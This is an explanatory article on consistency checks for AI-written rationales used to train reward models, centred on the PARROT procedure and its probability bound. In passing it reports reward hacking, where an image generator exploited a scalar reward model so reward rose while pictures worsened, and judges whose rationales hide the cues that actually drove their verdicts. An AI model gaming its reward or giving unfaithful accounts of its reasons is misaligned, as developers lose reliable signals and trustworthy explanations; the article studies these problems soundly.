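# Checking whether a written rationale alone recovers the verdict it supports: consistency tests for AI-generated justifications used as training data

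## Preference labels, AI judges and written rationales

Developers of chatbots and image generators train them partly on human choices. A person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, and a program learns from many thousands of these picks to predict which outputs people will like. The records usually include the choice but not the reason for it. Asking people to write down their reasons is slow and expensive, so some developers have an AI system write a justification for each recorded choice and then train other systems on those justifications. Some of the justifications are useless or wrong, and there are far too many for anyone to read. A consistency check sorts them automatically by testing whether each justification alone is enough to recover the choice it is meant to support.

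### From human choices to a score

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same request and a label recording which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbot answers. A person asked who the South African president was. One chatbot gave only a name, Jacob Zuma (reply A). Another answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source (reply B). The person preferred the second reply, so the label is B.

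A reward model turns pairs like this into a scoring rule. Developers usually start from a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word. They remove the part that outputs words and put in its place a small component that outputs one number, a score for the request and the reply taken together. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the chance of a person preferring B to A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

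$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead for B gives B a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. If the label is B, the penalty is 0.13 when the model scores B two points higher and 2.13 when it scores A two points higher. Adding a hundred points to every score would change no prediction, because only the difference between scores matters.

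After training, the reward model can score outputs that no person has compared. It scores outputs from a chatbot or an image generator, and the developer then trains that system further to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and, as Liu and colleagues warn, the system in training may exploit its weaknesses. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *RationalRewards*. When they trained the image generator Qwen-Image against a reward model that returns only a number, the reward kept rising while the pictures got worse, and the generator's benchmark score fell from 78.4 to 75.6. Another generator, however, gained about two points from the same reward.

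One problem is that a preference label doesn't record why a reply was chosen. The person who chose B may have done so because the name was right, because it advised checking a recent source, because it was a full sentence, or just because it was longer. These reasons fit the label equally well but lead to different scores on the next question. If length is what gets learned, a long wrong reply will score higher than a short correct one. More pairs help because some will compare a short correct reply with a long wrong one. But if length and accuracy go together throughout the data, no number of labels will separate them.

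A label is also a relative judgement. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the preferred reply is often better than the alternative without being correct. The label can also be a mistake. Lambert lists several known biases in human preference data, including preferences for long replies, flattery, certain kinds of formatting and good openings.

Most developers nevertheless have labels without reasons, because choices are easy to collect. The image generator Midjourney shows its users several pictures for each request, and companies of this kind train on which picture the user chose. Even *EnGRICH* (2026), a project on learning from human critiques, uses 48,000 preference pairs that have labels but no critiques. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of one from an AI system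 at less than a cent. Writing an explanation takes a person longer than clicking, and Wang and colleagues call human-written rationales prohibitively expensive at scale.

### Judges that write, and who teaches them

A judge is a model used to decide which of two outputs is better, and its answer is a verdict. The judge is often an ordinary language model given suitable instructions. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a well-known test of chatbots. Under these instructions, the model compares two replies, gives a short explanation and ends with a fixed code for the first reply, the second or a tie. It is also told to ignore the order and length of the replies, but it may not do so. Researchers call the explanation a rationale, which means the written justification offered for a verdict or a label.

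Unlike a reward model that returns one number, a written rationale gives reasons that people can read and check. A score of 1.7 for the reply "Jacob Zuma" gives a developer no claim to dispute or error to fix. If a rationale says the reply is wrong because Zuma left office in 2018, anyone can look up the date and see what a better reply would have to change. Wang and colleagues use critiques this way, to identify what went wrong in a first picture and rewrite the request.

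Generative reward models can do the same job as models that return only a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write an evaluation, then a verdict, and use the log of the probability the model assigns to that verdict as the reward. Writing an evaluation first does not reliably make the reward more accurate. Lambert says generative reward models tend to trail the older kind on tests of reward models, whereas Wang and colleagues report that theirs judges pictures better than the open models that return only a number. At least until the accuracy results agree, the case for rationales has to rest on what they contain.

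A developer who wants a small, cheap judge that writes good rationales usually fine-tunes a language model on examples of them. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a set of prompts, each paired with a desired response. It raises the probability the model assigns to each response, given its prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a judge, the prompt contains the request and the two outputs, and the response contains the rationale and the verdict.

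When another model writes those responses, that model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The teacher is usually larger. Wang and colleagues use a teacher with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 8 billion. Fine-tuning does not test whether a response is true. If the teacher wrote that reply A was rude, the student learns to write similar sentences about similar replies. Errors in the examples therefore have to be removed before training starts.

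### Before the verdict or after the label

A model can write a rationale before or after it chooses an answer, and the two kinds of rationale can look alike. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls these orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. In the first, the model writes an explanation from the input alone and then uses it to reach an answer. In the second, it chooses an answer and then writes an explanation given that answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had earlier made much the same distinction between "reasoning" and "rationalizing" explanations, based on whether the writer starts with a label.

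An anchored rationale is written after the verdict, and the verdict is someone else's. The developer gives the teacher the request, the two outputs and the human's preference label, and asks it to explain the label. Supplying the label is reasonable because a teacher that judges for itself will sometimes pick the output the person rejected and then argue for it.

The drawback is that a capable writer can make a case for either side. Given the label B, a teacher can point out that B gets the name right and is sensibly cautious. Given the label A by mistake, it could write that A answers in two words while B hedges and sends the user elsewhere, and that rationale would read quite well. The teacher also has no access to the actual reasons of the person who chose, so it supplies a reason that somebody might have had.

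Once in use, the student gets no label, so it has to write its rationale before reaching a verdict. But it learns to do this from rationales that the teacher wrote to defend an answer it had already been given.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose the teacher justifies the label B by writing, "B is better because it names the sitting president, while A names a man who left office in 2018." That sentence could be good in at least four ways.

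*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of plausibility, which is how convincing a rationale is to a reader. The sentence about the sitting president is plausible by this definition. Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text, so somebody who believed that Zuma was still in office would find the same sentence absurd.

Predictive sufficiency means that a rationale contains enough information to predict the label. The sentence has it, since nobody who read it would answer A. "Both replies name a man who has been president of South Africa" lacks it, because the remark is true and sensible but doesn't favor either reply. Wang and colleagues use the term for what they require of a valid rationale, and they state that a plausible text may lack it. Older research uses "sufficiency" alone for a different test. As Sun explains,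 researchers keep only the words of an input that an explanation has marked as important and check whether the model still gives its original answer. That test is about recovering the model's own prediction, whereas Wang and colleagues want the rationale to predict a human choice.

A rationale is grounded if what it says about the judged outputs is true. "B is better because it gives the date on which Ramaphosa took office" is not grounded, because B gives no such date. A reader could still infer the label from it, and might well accept it without checking B. The terminology is not settled. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve qualities of a rationale and divides grounding among several of them, including hallucination (introducing information that the source does not contain) and consistency with the source. Its criterion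 for faithfulness is whether a rationale is supported by "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence", which combines two questions, since a rationale can match the evidence perfectly without having played any part in the computation.

A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the verdict. Suppose a judge always picks the longer reply and then writes the sentence about the sitting president. The sentence is convincing, points to B and is true of both replies, but it is not faithful, because the judge chose by length. Given a long reply naming Zuma and a short one naming Ramaphosa, the same judge would pick the one naming Zuma. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that a correct argument for an answer exists independently of how any model arrived at it.

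Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation, so reading a rationale more carefully will not settle the question. They add that when a separate component learns from example explanations to explain a model's decision, its text is not guaranteed to be faithful. Writing the rationale before the verdict does not guarantee faithfulness either, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges rarely acknowledge the cues that changed their verdicts. With an anchored rationale, the teacher received the label and reached no verdict of its own, so it is unclear whose verdict the text could be faithful to. Faithfulness starts to matter in practice when the student begins to judge and people read its rationales as an account of why it chose its verdicts.

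### The consistency check

To run the check, the developer gives a judge the rationale without the label and asks which of the two outputs is better. The developer keeps the rationale for training the student if the judge's verdict matches the label, and discards it otherwise.

Wang and colleagues built this step into PARROT, the procedure behind their RationalRewards model, to enforce predictive sufficiency, the property it addresses most directly. A judge would answer B after reading that B names the sitting president, but it might equally answer B after reading that B gives a date that appears nowhere in the reply, and it would very likely answer B after reading only that B is better. Recovering the label therefore doesn't show that the rationale is accurate or that it gives a specific reason for the verdict.

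## How the check is carried out, step by step

PARROT, short for Preference-Anchored Rationalization, starts from about 80,000 image preference pairs. Wang and colleagues took 30,000 from EditReward, an image-editing dataset, and 50,000 from HPDv3 and RapidData, whose images are generated from text alone. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a vision-language model that takes in images and text and replies in text, writes the rationales. The same model later acts as the judge and tries to recover the labels from them. A smaller model then learns from the rationales that pass this check. On their project page, Wang and colleagues call the three stages anchored rationale generation, consistency filtering and student distillation.

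### Writing the rationale with the label in view

For an editing pair, the teacher receives the user's instruction, the source image and the two edited images, A and B. The prompt lists four aspects to compare. Text faithfulness is how accurately an edit follows the instruction, and image faithfulness is how well it preserves the parts of the source image that the instruction doesn't ask to change. (Both terms describe the edit, not whether a rationale reports what produced a verdict.) Physical and visual quality covers faults such as wrong shadows, distorted anatomy and visible seams. Text rendering covers the spelling and legibility of any words the instruction asks for.

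The teacher scores each aspect on a scale from 1 to 4, with a description for each whole number. For image faithfulness, a 4 means the edit kept or correctly transformed everything relevant in the source, and a 1 means it ignored or destroyed key elements. The prompt specifies decimal scores because two edits of similar quality would often get the same whole number. The teacher marks text rendering as not applicable if the instruction involves no text, and image faithfulness as not applicable if the pair comes from plain image generation, which has no source image.

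The line after the scales, "Hint: human preference is:" followed by the label, makes this an anchored rationale. The rest of the prompt sets the output format. The teacher first states how it understands the request. For each aspect, it then writes a justification, a score for A, a score for B and a winner, which may be a tie. It ends with a summary of the whole comparison. The format has no line for an overall winner, so readers have to infer the overall verdict from the summary and the aspect results. The prompt also doesn't require every aspect to favor the preferred picture, and people often prefer an edit that is worse in some respect.

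Wang and colleagues include the hint because even strong models often misjudge small visual details. Without a label, this teacher agreed with people on 64 to 76% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Even with the hint, some of the teacher's rationales contradict the label and support the other picture.

### Asking again without the label

The prompt for the check is much shorter. It omits the hint and contains the user's instruction, the teacher's whole rationale (including the scores and the aspect winners), and a question about which image is preferred overall. The only allowed answers are A, B or a tie. The same model answers in a new query, so the label can reach it only through the rationale.

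Every label names one of the two pictures, so a tie never matches the label. After a tie, the check discards the rationale along with its pair and label, as it does when the judge picks the wrong picture.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a desk and writes, "Replace the red mug with a glass of water and leave everything else alone." Edit A adds a convincing glass with a proper shadow but removes a notebook that lay beside the mug. Edit B keeps the notebook, but its glass casts no shadow. The person preferred B. The table gives three rationales the teacher might write, with A's score listed before B's.

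| | Notebook rationale | Shadow rationale | Vague rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text faithfulness | 3.9 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 3.5 / 3.5 |
| Image faithfulness | 2.1 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 3.8 | 3.5 / 3.5 |
| Physical and visual quality | 3.8 / 3.1 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 3.5 / 3.5 |
| Text rendering | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Summary | "B changes only the mug, while A also removes the notebook." | "A looks real, while the glass in B seems pasted on." | "Both edits replace the mug and look fine." |
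| Judge's answer without the label | B | A | Tie |
| Result | Kept | Discarded | Discarded |

The notebook rationale passes even though it scores A higher on physical quality, because the gap on image faithfulness is larger and the summary explains why that matters more for this request. In the shadow rationale, the teacher argued for A despite having the label B in its prompt. It also overlooked the missing notebook, so it gave both edits 3.8 for image faithfulness. The judge answers A only because the text favors A. The vague rationale describes two decent edits fairly well, but it would teach a student nothing about choosing between them.

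### The formula and the prompt

Wang and colleagues also write the check as an equation:

$$\mathcal{C}(x, y, z) = \mathbb{I}\left[\arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{Teacher}}(y' \mid x, z) = y\right]$$

Here $z$ is the rationale, $y$ is the label and $x$ is the comparison (the request and both images). $P_{\text{Teacher}}(y' \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the teacher assigns to a verdict $y'$ given $x$ and $z$. The arg max is the verdict with the highest probability, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues keep the triple $(x, y, z)$ only if $\mathcal{C} = 1$.

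A rationale either passes or fails, and the training set does not record by how much. If the judge gives B a probability of 90% after reading the notebook rationale, the rationale passes. It would also pass with 40% for B, 35% for A and 25% for a tie. With the printed prompt, the judge gives an answer in words and no probabilities. That answer matches the arg max if the program always takes the judge's most probable answer. If the program samples at random, a borderline rationale can pass on one run and fail on the next.

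A more important difference is that the formula conditions on $x$, which includes the images, while the printed prompt contains the instruction and the rationale but no images. The prompts for the other stages introduce and number their images, but this one only refers to an evaluation of two images. Wang and colleagues introduce the formula as a test of whether the rationale "alone" is enough, yet their derivation conditions on both $x$ and $z$. The prompt is probably the better guide to what they ran, since it matches their description in words and is the text they say they used.

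A judge with the images could look at the desk, notice the missing notebook and answer B, so the vague rationale would pass without having contributed anything. The judge could also catch the mistake in the shadow rationale and overrule it. A judge with only text can do neither, so the check in the printed prompt is stricter about vague rationales but has no direct way to detect false ones.

Earlier research had shown that a judge may make little use of a rationale when it also sees the input. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their system writes one explanation for each of the three possible labels, and a trained classifier then picks a label. One version of the classifier read the two sentences and all three explanations together as one text and was right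 91.7% of the time. When Kumar and Talukdar erased the explanations, it was still right 91.2% of the time. Classifiers given only the explanations scored between 84 and 88%, so the explanations did contain most of the information. These figures do not carry over directly to PARROT's judge, which is a general model not specially trained for the check, but they are still a good reason to leave the images out of a test of the rationale.

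The explanation-only version of NILE is the closest forerunner of PARROT's re-query, but its classifier had rival explanations to compare. In one of Kumar and Talukdar's examples, the first sentence is about two men in a bicycle race and the second is about people catching fish. The explanation for "follows" is that catching fish is a form of competition, and the explanation for "contradicts" is that competing and catching are different actions. PARROT's judge reads only the rationale that the teacher wrote for an answer it already had, with no rationale for the other picture. NILE also used the classifier's choice as the system's answer, whereas PARROT uses the judge's answer only to decide which training examples to keep.

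Even earlier, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human-written explanations for the same task in *e-SNLI* and trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone. It was correct 96.83% of the time. Hase and colleagues later treated such recovery as a sign that an explanation leaks its label.

Camburu and colleagues warned that an explanation alone does not always determine the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" implies that a person is in the park and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Rationales about pictures have the same problem. "B removed the notebook" counts against B if the user asked for everything else to stay, but in B's favor if the user wanted a tidy desk. PARROT's check prompt must therefore include the user's instruction, even though it omits the images.

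### What the filter kept and discarded

About 72% of the rationales passed, leaving about 57,600 of the 80,000 pairs. Roughly 21,600 of the 30,000 editing pairs remained, and roughly 36,000 of the 50,000 others. Both of these counts are exactly 72% of their starting numbers, so Wang and colleagues may have applied the overall rate to each group without counting them separately. The figures therefore cannot show whether rationales for edits fail more often than rationales for generated pictures. The share of rationales that passed equals the share of pairs that remained, which fits a procedure with one rationale per pair and no second attempt after a failure.

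Wang and colleagues take the pass rate as a sign that anchoring produces largely coherent rationales. It looks less impressive beside the 64 to 76% agreement that the same teacher reached on benchmarks without being shown a label. The benchmarks contain different pairs, so the comparison is rough. But the teacher had the answer in its prompt, so if the hint had worked fully, the pass rate should have been much closer to 100%. Perhaps the teacher often gave its own verdict despite the hint. Vague writing, or a judge that misread good rationales, would also lower the rate.

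The authors describe three common kinds of rejected rationale, without giving the share of each:

- Some rationales described things that were not in the pictures, such as a clear sunset behind the subject when no sunset was visible, and this led the judge to the wrong verdict.
- Some favored the picture that the person had rejected, even though the teacher had the label. Wang and colleagues saw this particularly when the two pictures were close in quality.
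- Some offered only generic praise or criticism, for example that both images were of reasonable quality.

The sunset rationale failed because the invented detail supported the wrong picture. An invented sunset in the preferred picture would have helped it pass.

If the teacher ignores the label mainly in close cases, the filter will remove more close cases than clear ones, and the student will train on fewer of the comparisons that are hardest to judge. Losing these pairs could help or hurt, since some of them may have had unreliable labels.

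### From kept rationales to a student

The student is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a smaller model of the same family. It learns from the kept pairs by ordinary fine-tuning, with the hint removed from the prompt. The loss is $-\log P_\theta(z, y \mid x)$, which trains the student to produce both the rationale $z$ and the label $y$ from only the request and the pictures, $x$.

Training an image generator requires a score for each image, so comparisons are not enough. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on pairs often fails to critique a single image because it has come to depend on a second one for contrast. They therefore reuse the kept rationales as hints for scoring single images.

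The teacher now receives the instruction, the source image, one of the two edits, a note saying whether that edit was A or B, and the kept rationale. It writes a score and a justification for each aspect of that edit alone. When it scores edit A of the desk, for instance, its input includes the notebook rationale, so it can check for a missing notebook. The prompt lets the teacher use anything helpful in the rationale, but the teacher must not mention it and must write as if the assessment were entirely its own. The student is therefore trained on assessments that leave out the rationale the teacher relied on.

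These single-image texts get no consistency check of their own, because a picture on its own has no preference label to recover. Wang and colleagues argue that the new texts inherit their quality from the filtered rationales, but they name two ways this could fail. The ranking of two pictures may be right while both scores are too high, or a picture's score may still depend on the other picture in the original pair.

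The order of scores and justifications also differs between the two formats. In the format for pairs, each justification comes before its scores. In the format for single images, the score for each aspect comes before its justification, although Wang and colleagues describe RationalRewards as a model that critiques before it scores.

The kept editing pairs yielded about 43,200 single-image examples, two for each pair. The other 36,000 pairs yielded about 55,000. Two per pair would have been 72,000, so some examples must have dropped out. The student trains on the single-image examples and the pairs together.

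### Hints and answer filters before PARROT

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already tried giving a model the answer and asking it for the reasoning. Their method, *STaR*, teaches a language model to reason, using questions that have correct answers but no worked reasoning. The model first attempts every question, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. If the answer is correct, the reasoning goes into the training set. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.

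In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The generated reasoning is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and it ends with "grocery cart". When a hinted attempt ends in the right answer, they add it to the training set without the hint in its prompt. They then fine-tune the original model on everything collected so far and repeat the process with the fine-tuned model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 68.8% without the hinted attempts and 72.5% with them.

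STaR and PARROT both hide the hint from the model during training, but they filter rationales differently. In STaR, the model writes the reasoning and the answer in one pass while the hint is still in its prompt, so a correct answer after a hint may mean only that the model copied it. PARROT removes the label and queries the judge again, so a rationale that goes off topic or supports the other side no longer passes just because the judge can read the answer outside the rationale. This separate query is less effective against a rationale that simply includes the verdict, since the judge can still read it there.

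Zelikman and colleagues found that correct answers can come with poor reasoning. Some of the rationales that reached the correct answer just asserted that it had the property in the question, without explaining why. They also tried replacing the hints with more random sampling, hoping the model would find more correct answers unaided. It did, but more of those answers followed from incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on them were consistently worse than models trained without hints or extra sampling.

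Later papers still use STaR's method, which keeps only rationales that lead to a correct answer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes this rule and brings it into research on reward models. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main baseline for repeated self-training, but adds that the method often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

Zelikman and colleagues warned that STaR produces many poor rationales when guessing often gives the right answer, as in binary decisions, and they left filtering out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. This limitation matters especially for preference pairs because they have only two options. A random guess is right half the time, compared with about 20% of the time on a question with five options. PARROT's judge can also answer with a tie, which reduces lucky passes, provided that it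 does so when the rationale gives it no basis for choosing.

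## The probability argument behind the check

Wang and colleagues derive PARROT from a standard probability argument that treats the rationale as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody recorded but that would help explain the data. A preference dataset contains the comparison $x$ (the request and both pictures) and the label $y$, but not the rationale $z$. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), adding a hidden text is useful when the direct step from $x$ to $y$ is harder to model than the two steps from $x$ to $z$ and then to $y$. For example, a model can choose between two edits of a desk picture more easily after noting a missing notebook than at a glance.

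### Deriving the bound

Take the two edits of the desk again, with the label B. Suppose the student could write only the three rationales from the earlier table, with these made-up probabilities:

| Rationale $z$ | Chance that the student writes it, $P(z \mid x)$ | Chance that it then answers B, $P(y \mid x,z)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Shadow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
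| Vague | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.70, which is the student's total probability of answering B. In general,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,z)$$

Training should make this probability as high as possible for the recorded labels. A real student could write far more texts than any computer could add up, so developers work with a quantity that is easier to estimate and never exceeds $\log P(y \mid x)$. (All logarithms here are natural. The log of a probability is 0 for a certainty and falls further below 0 as the event becomes less likely.)

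The derivation brings in a second writer, who knows the label. Its probability of writing $z$ is $q(z \mid x,y)$, and in PARROT this writer is the teacher with the hint in its prompt. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z q(z \mid x,y)\,\frac{P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,z)}{q(z \mid x,y)}$$

The sum is now an average of the fraction over the rationales that the second writer produces. The symbol for such an average is $\mathbb{E}_q$. Jensen's inequality states that the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. For the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, the log of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logs is −1.20. Taking the log inside the average therefore gives something smaller or equal:

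$$\log P(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,z)}{q(z \mid x,y)}\right]$$

The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the right-hand side splits in two:

$$\log P(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_q[\log P(y \mid x,z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,P(z \mid x)\big)$$

This is the evidence lower bound, with the label as the evidence. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\,(q/P)$ over texts drawn from $q$. It is 0 when the two writers produce every text with the same probability, and it grows as the second writer puts more probability on texts that the first would rarely produce.

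The bound falls short of $\log P(y \mid x)$ by the divergence between $q$ and the posterior, $P(z \mid x,y)$. The posterior is each rationale's share of the occasions on which the student answers B. In the example, the notebook rationale accounts for 0.63 of 0.70, or 90%, the vague one for about 7% and the shadow one for about 3%. A second writer that produced rationales in these proportions would close the gap. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the posterior reweights the texts a model would write anyway by how likely each one makes a correct answer.

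The bound is standard, and *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) gives its general form. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, had already applied it to written explanations of labels, starting from as few as 70 human explanations per dataset. How closely PARROT follows the bound needs to be tested.

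### What each term rewards

The first term, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log P(y \mid x,z)]$, is high when the student would give the recorded label after reading the rationale. The KL term is low when a student without the label could plausibly have written the same rationale. It penalizes rationales that rely on hindsight, such as a long argument about a tiny difference in shadow that nobody would single out without knowing which picture won.

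Wang and colleagues match three terms to their three stages, although the bound has only two terms. The first stage, anchored generation, supplies $q$. They assign the consistency check to the first term and student training to the KL term. With $q$ fixed, only $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log P(z \mid x)]$ in the KL term depends on the student, and this is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the rationales.

The actual loss, $-\log P(z,y \mid x)$, also includes the term $-\log P(y \mid x,z)$, which falls as the student gives the right verdict more probability after the rationale. The last stage therefore reduces both terms. It is the only stage that changes the student's probabilities; the check only selects the student's training data.

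PARROT has no stage that selects rationales for a low KL term, so it keeps both obvious rationales and those the student could never have reached without the label, and the student has to imitate both. Zhou, Hu and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that explanations written with a label differ from those available at test time, when there is no label. They mixed in explanations retrieved from similar sentences to narrow the difference.

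The mismatch can make a model trained on such rationales perform worse. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model solve 935 math problems in two ways, once from the problem alone and once with the correct answer in the prompt and a request to reason toward it. From both sets they kept only solutions with the right final answer, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. On the test set MATH-500, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1% and the other scored 78.9%.

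Most of the loss came from the instruction to reason toward the answer. When the prompt showed the answer with a more neutral instruction, the loss was only about a point. Multiple-choice tests also showed no loss. PARROT's prompt gives the label as a hint without explicitly telling the teacher to argue for it, and its student chooses between two pictures, so a 16-point drop is probably a poor estimate of the effect there.

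Hints can also help when the selection accounts for both terms. Zhou, Liu and colleagues drew eight hinted texts per question and chose the one with the highest weight. The weight is how often a text leads to a correct answer, multiplied by the ratio of the text's probability without the hint to its probability with the hint. When they removed the hint from the writer, the trained model's average on five math benchmarks fell from 55.7 to 48.2. PARROT's check uses a rough version of the first factor and omits the second.

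### Does filtering maximize the first term?

Wang and colleagues say the check approximates maximizing the first term, because it restricts $q$ to rationales under which the label is likely. The approximation is roughly right but loose in several ways.

The first term contains the student's probability of the label, but the check uses the teacher's, which is the wrong model and four times as large. If the teacher gives B a probability of 0.9 after reading a rationale and the student gives it 0.6, the log probabilities are −0.11 and −0.51. A clear rationale will usually lead both models to the same answer, so the difference probably matters most for borderline texts.

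The first term also depends on how likely a rationale makes the label, which a pass or fail does not record. With two possible verdicts, rationales that make the label 51% and 99% likely both pass, but they contribute −0.67 and −0.01 respectively. A rationale at 49% fails, although it contributes −0.71, almost the same as the one at 51%. A pass therefore guarantees a score only slightly better than a coin toss would get.

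A hard filter would fit the theory exactly if every rationale fully determined the verdict. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) assume this for questions with definite answers in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, because the rationale ends by stating an answer, so the probability of the correct one is either 1 or 0. They argue that a good rationale for such a question should leave no doubt. The assumption is less natural for pictures, since a fair comparison of two close edits may well leave some doubt about which one a person would prefer.

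Raising the first term can lower the bound. Suppose the second writer produces the three desk rationales in the ideal proportions of 90%, 3% and 7%. The first term is −0.210, the KL term is 0.147, and the bound is −0.357, which equals $\log 0.7$. Filtering out the shadow and vague rationales leaves only the notebook rationale. This raises the first term to $\log 0.9$, or −0.105, but it also raises the KL term to $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.357, so the bound drops to −0.462. Filtering helps only once the student is trained on the remaining rationales. If the student learns to write the notebook rationale every time, the KL term falls to 0 and the student's probability of answering B rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

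### The pairs that disappear

The bound applies to each pair separately, and the training objective sums over all pairs in the dataset. Restricting $q$ for a pair would mean drawing rationales until one passed. PARROT instead seems to drop the pair after one failure, so the sum covers only the pairs that passed, and a high sum does not constrain how the student judges the rest.

The loss is also uneven. A pair's chance of entering the training set equals the share of the teacher's rationales for it that would pass, so it could be 95% for one pair and 40% for another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues derive the same effect for the common practice of sampling answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones. Each question counts in proportion to the model's accuracy on it, which shifts training toward easy questions.

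Phan and colleagues made a similar criticism of STaR. In their experiments, STaR found no valid rationale for about 8% of the training questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and about 20% of those in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Their method, which keeps one rationale per question in memory and tries for a new one each time the question comes up, failed on only about 1% of the questions in each dataset. With preference labels, retrying until a rationale passes would not always be an improvement, because some of the labels are wrong.

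### A rationale with no reasons in it

Now suppose the student writes no reasons. Given the two desk pictures, it writes "B is better" with probability 0.7 and "A is better" with probability 0.3, and then always gives the verdict it has written. Its probability of answering B is 0.7, as before. The second writer knows that the label is B and always writes "B is better".

The student always answers B after that sentence, so the first term is $\log 1$, which is 0, its maximum. The second writer always writes a sentence that the student writes 70% of the time, so the KL term is $\log(1/0.7)$, or about 0.357. Subtracting it from 0 gives a bound of $\log 0.7$, or about −0.357. This equals the log probability that the student answers B, because the student answers B only after writing "B is better".

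The table compares this case with the others. In the empty case, the student writes nothing and answers B with probability 0.7.

| What the second writer produces | First term | KL term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty text | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| The three desk rationales in ideal proportions | −0.210 | 0.147 | −0.357 |
| "B is better" | 0 | 0.357 | −0.357 |
| The notebook rationale every time | −0.105 | 0.357 | −0.462 |

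The full bound gives the same value to an empty text, a sensible mixture of reasons and a bare verdict. The first term alone is worse, because it ranks the bare verdict above the notebook rationale, while PARROT's check would pass both the verdict and the rationale.

The problem is general. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) showed in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* that models that compress and reconstruct data can have identical bounds but use their hidden variable fully or not at all. In one experiment, they generated data from a hidden two-way choice that carried 0.5 nats of information (nats are the units used with natural logs). A model trained on the bound reproduced the data almost perfectly, but its hidden variable carried 0.0002 nats. The same model recovered the hidden choice when they also required the variable to carry 0.5 nats. That requirement would not be enough for rationales, because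 "B is better" already carries plenty of information about the label.

Writers trained on objectives of this kind do learn such shortcuts. Phan and colleagues trained a writer that was given the answer, using a related method that weights each text by both factors. Some runs ended in empty rationales. In others, the writer imitated the student's usual reasoning, including its mistakes, and added the correct answer at the end. PARROT's teacher is not trained this way, so there is no training pressure toward bare verdicts, but the check would not prevent them.

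*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) adds a KL term to the reward because an explanation could otherwise score well by repeating the solution. The term discourages copying a long solution that the student would be very unlikely to produce on its own. It does much less against a verdict with two options, where the penalty for just stating the verdict is only 0.357 in the example, and 0.693 for a student that gives each picture an equal chance of being better. A detailed and useful rationale could easily get a larger penalty, because the student's probability is spread over many possible wordings.

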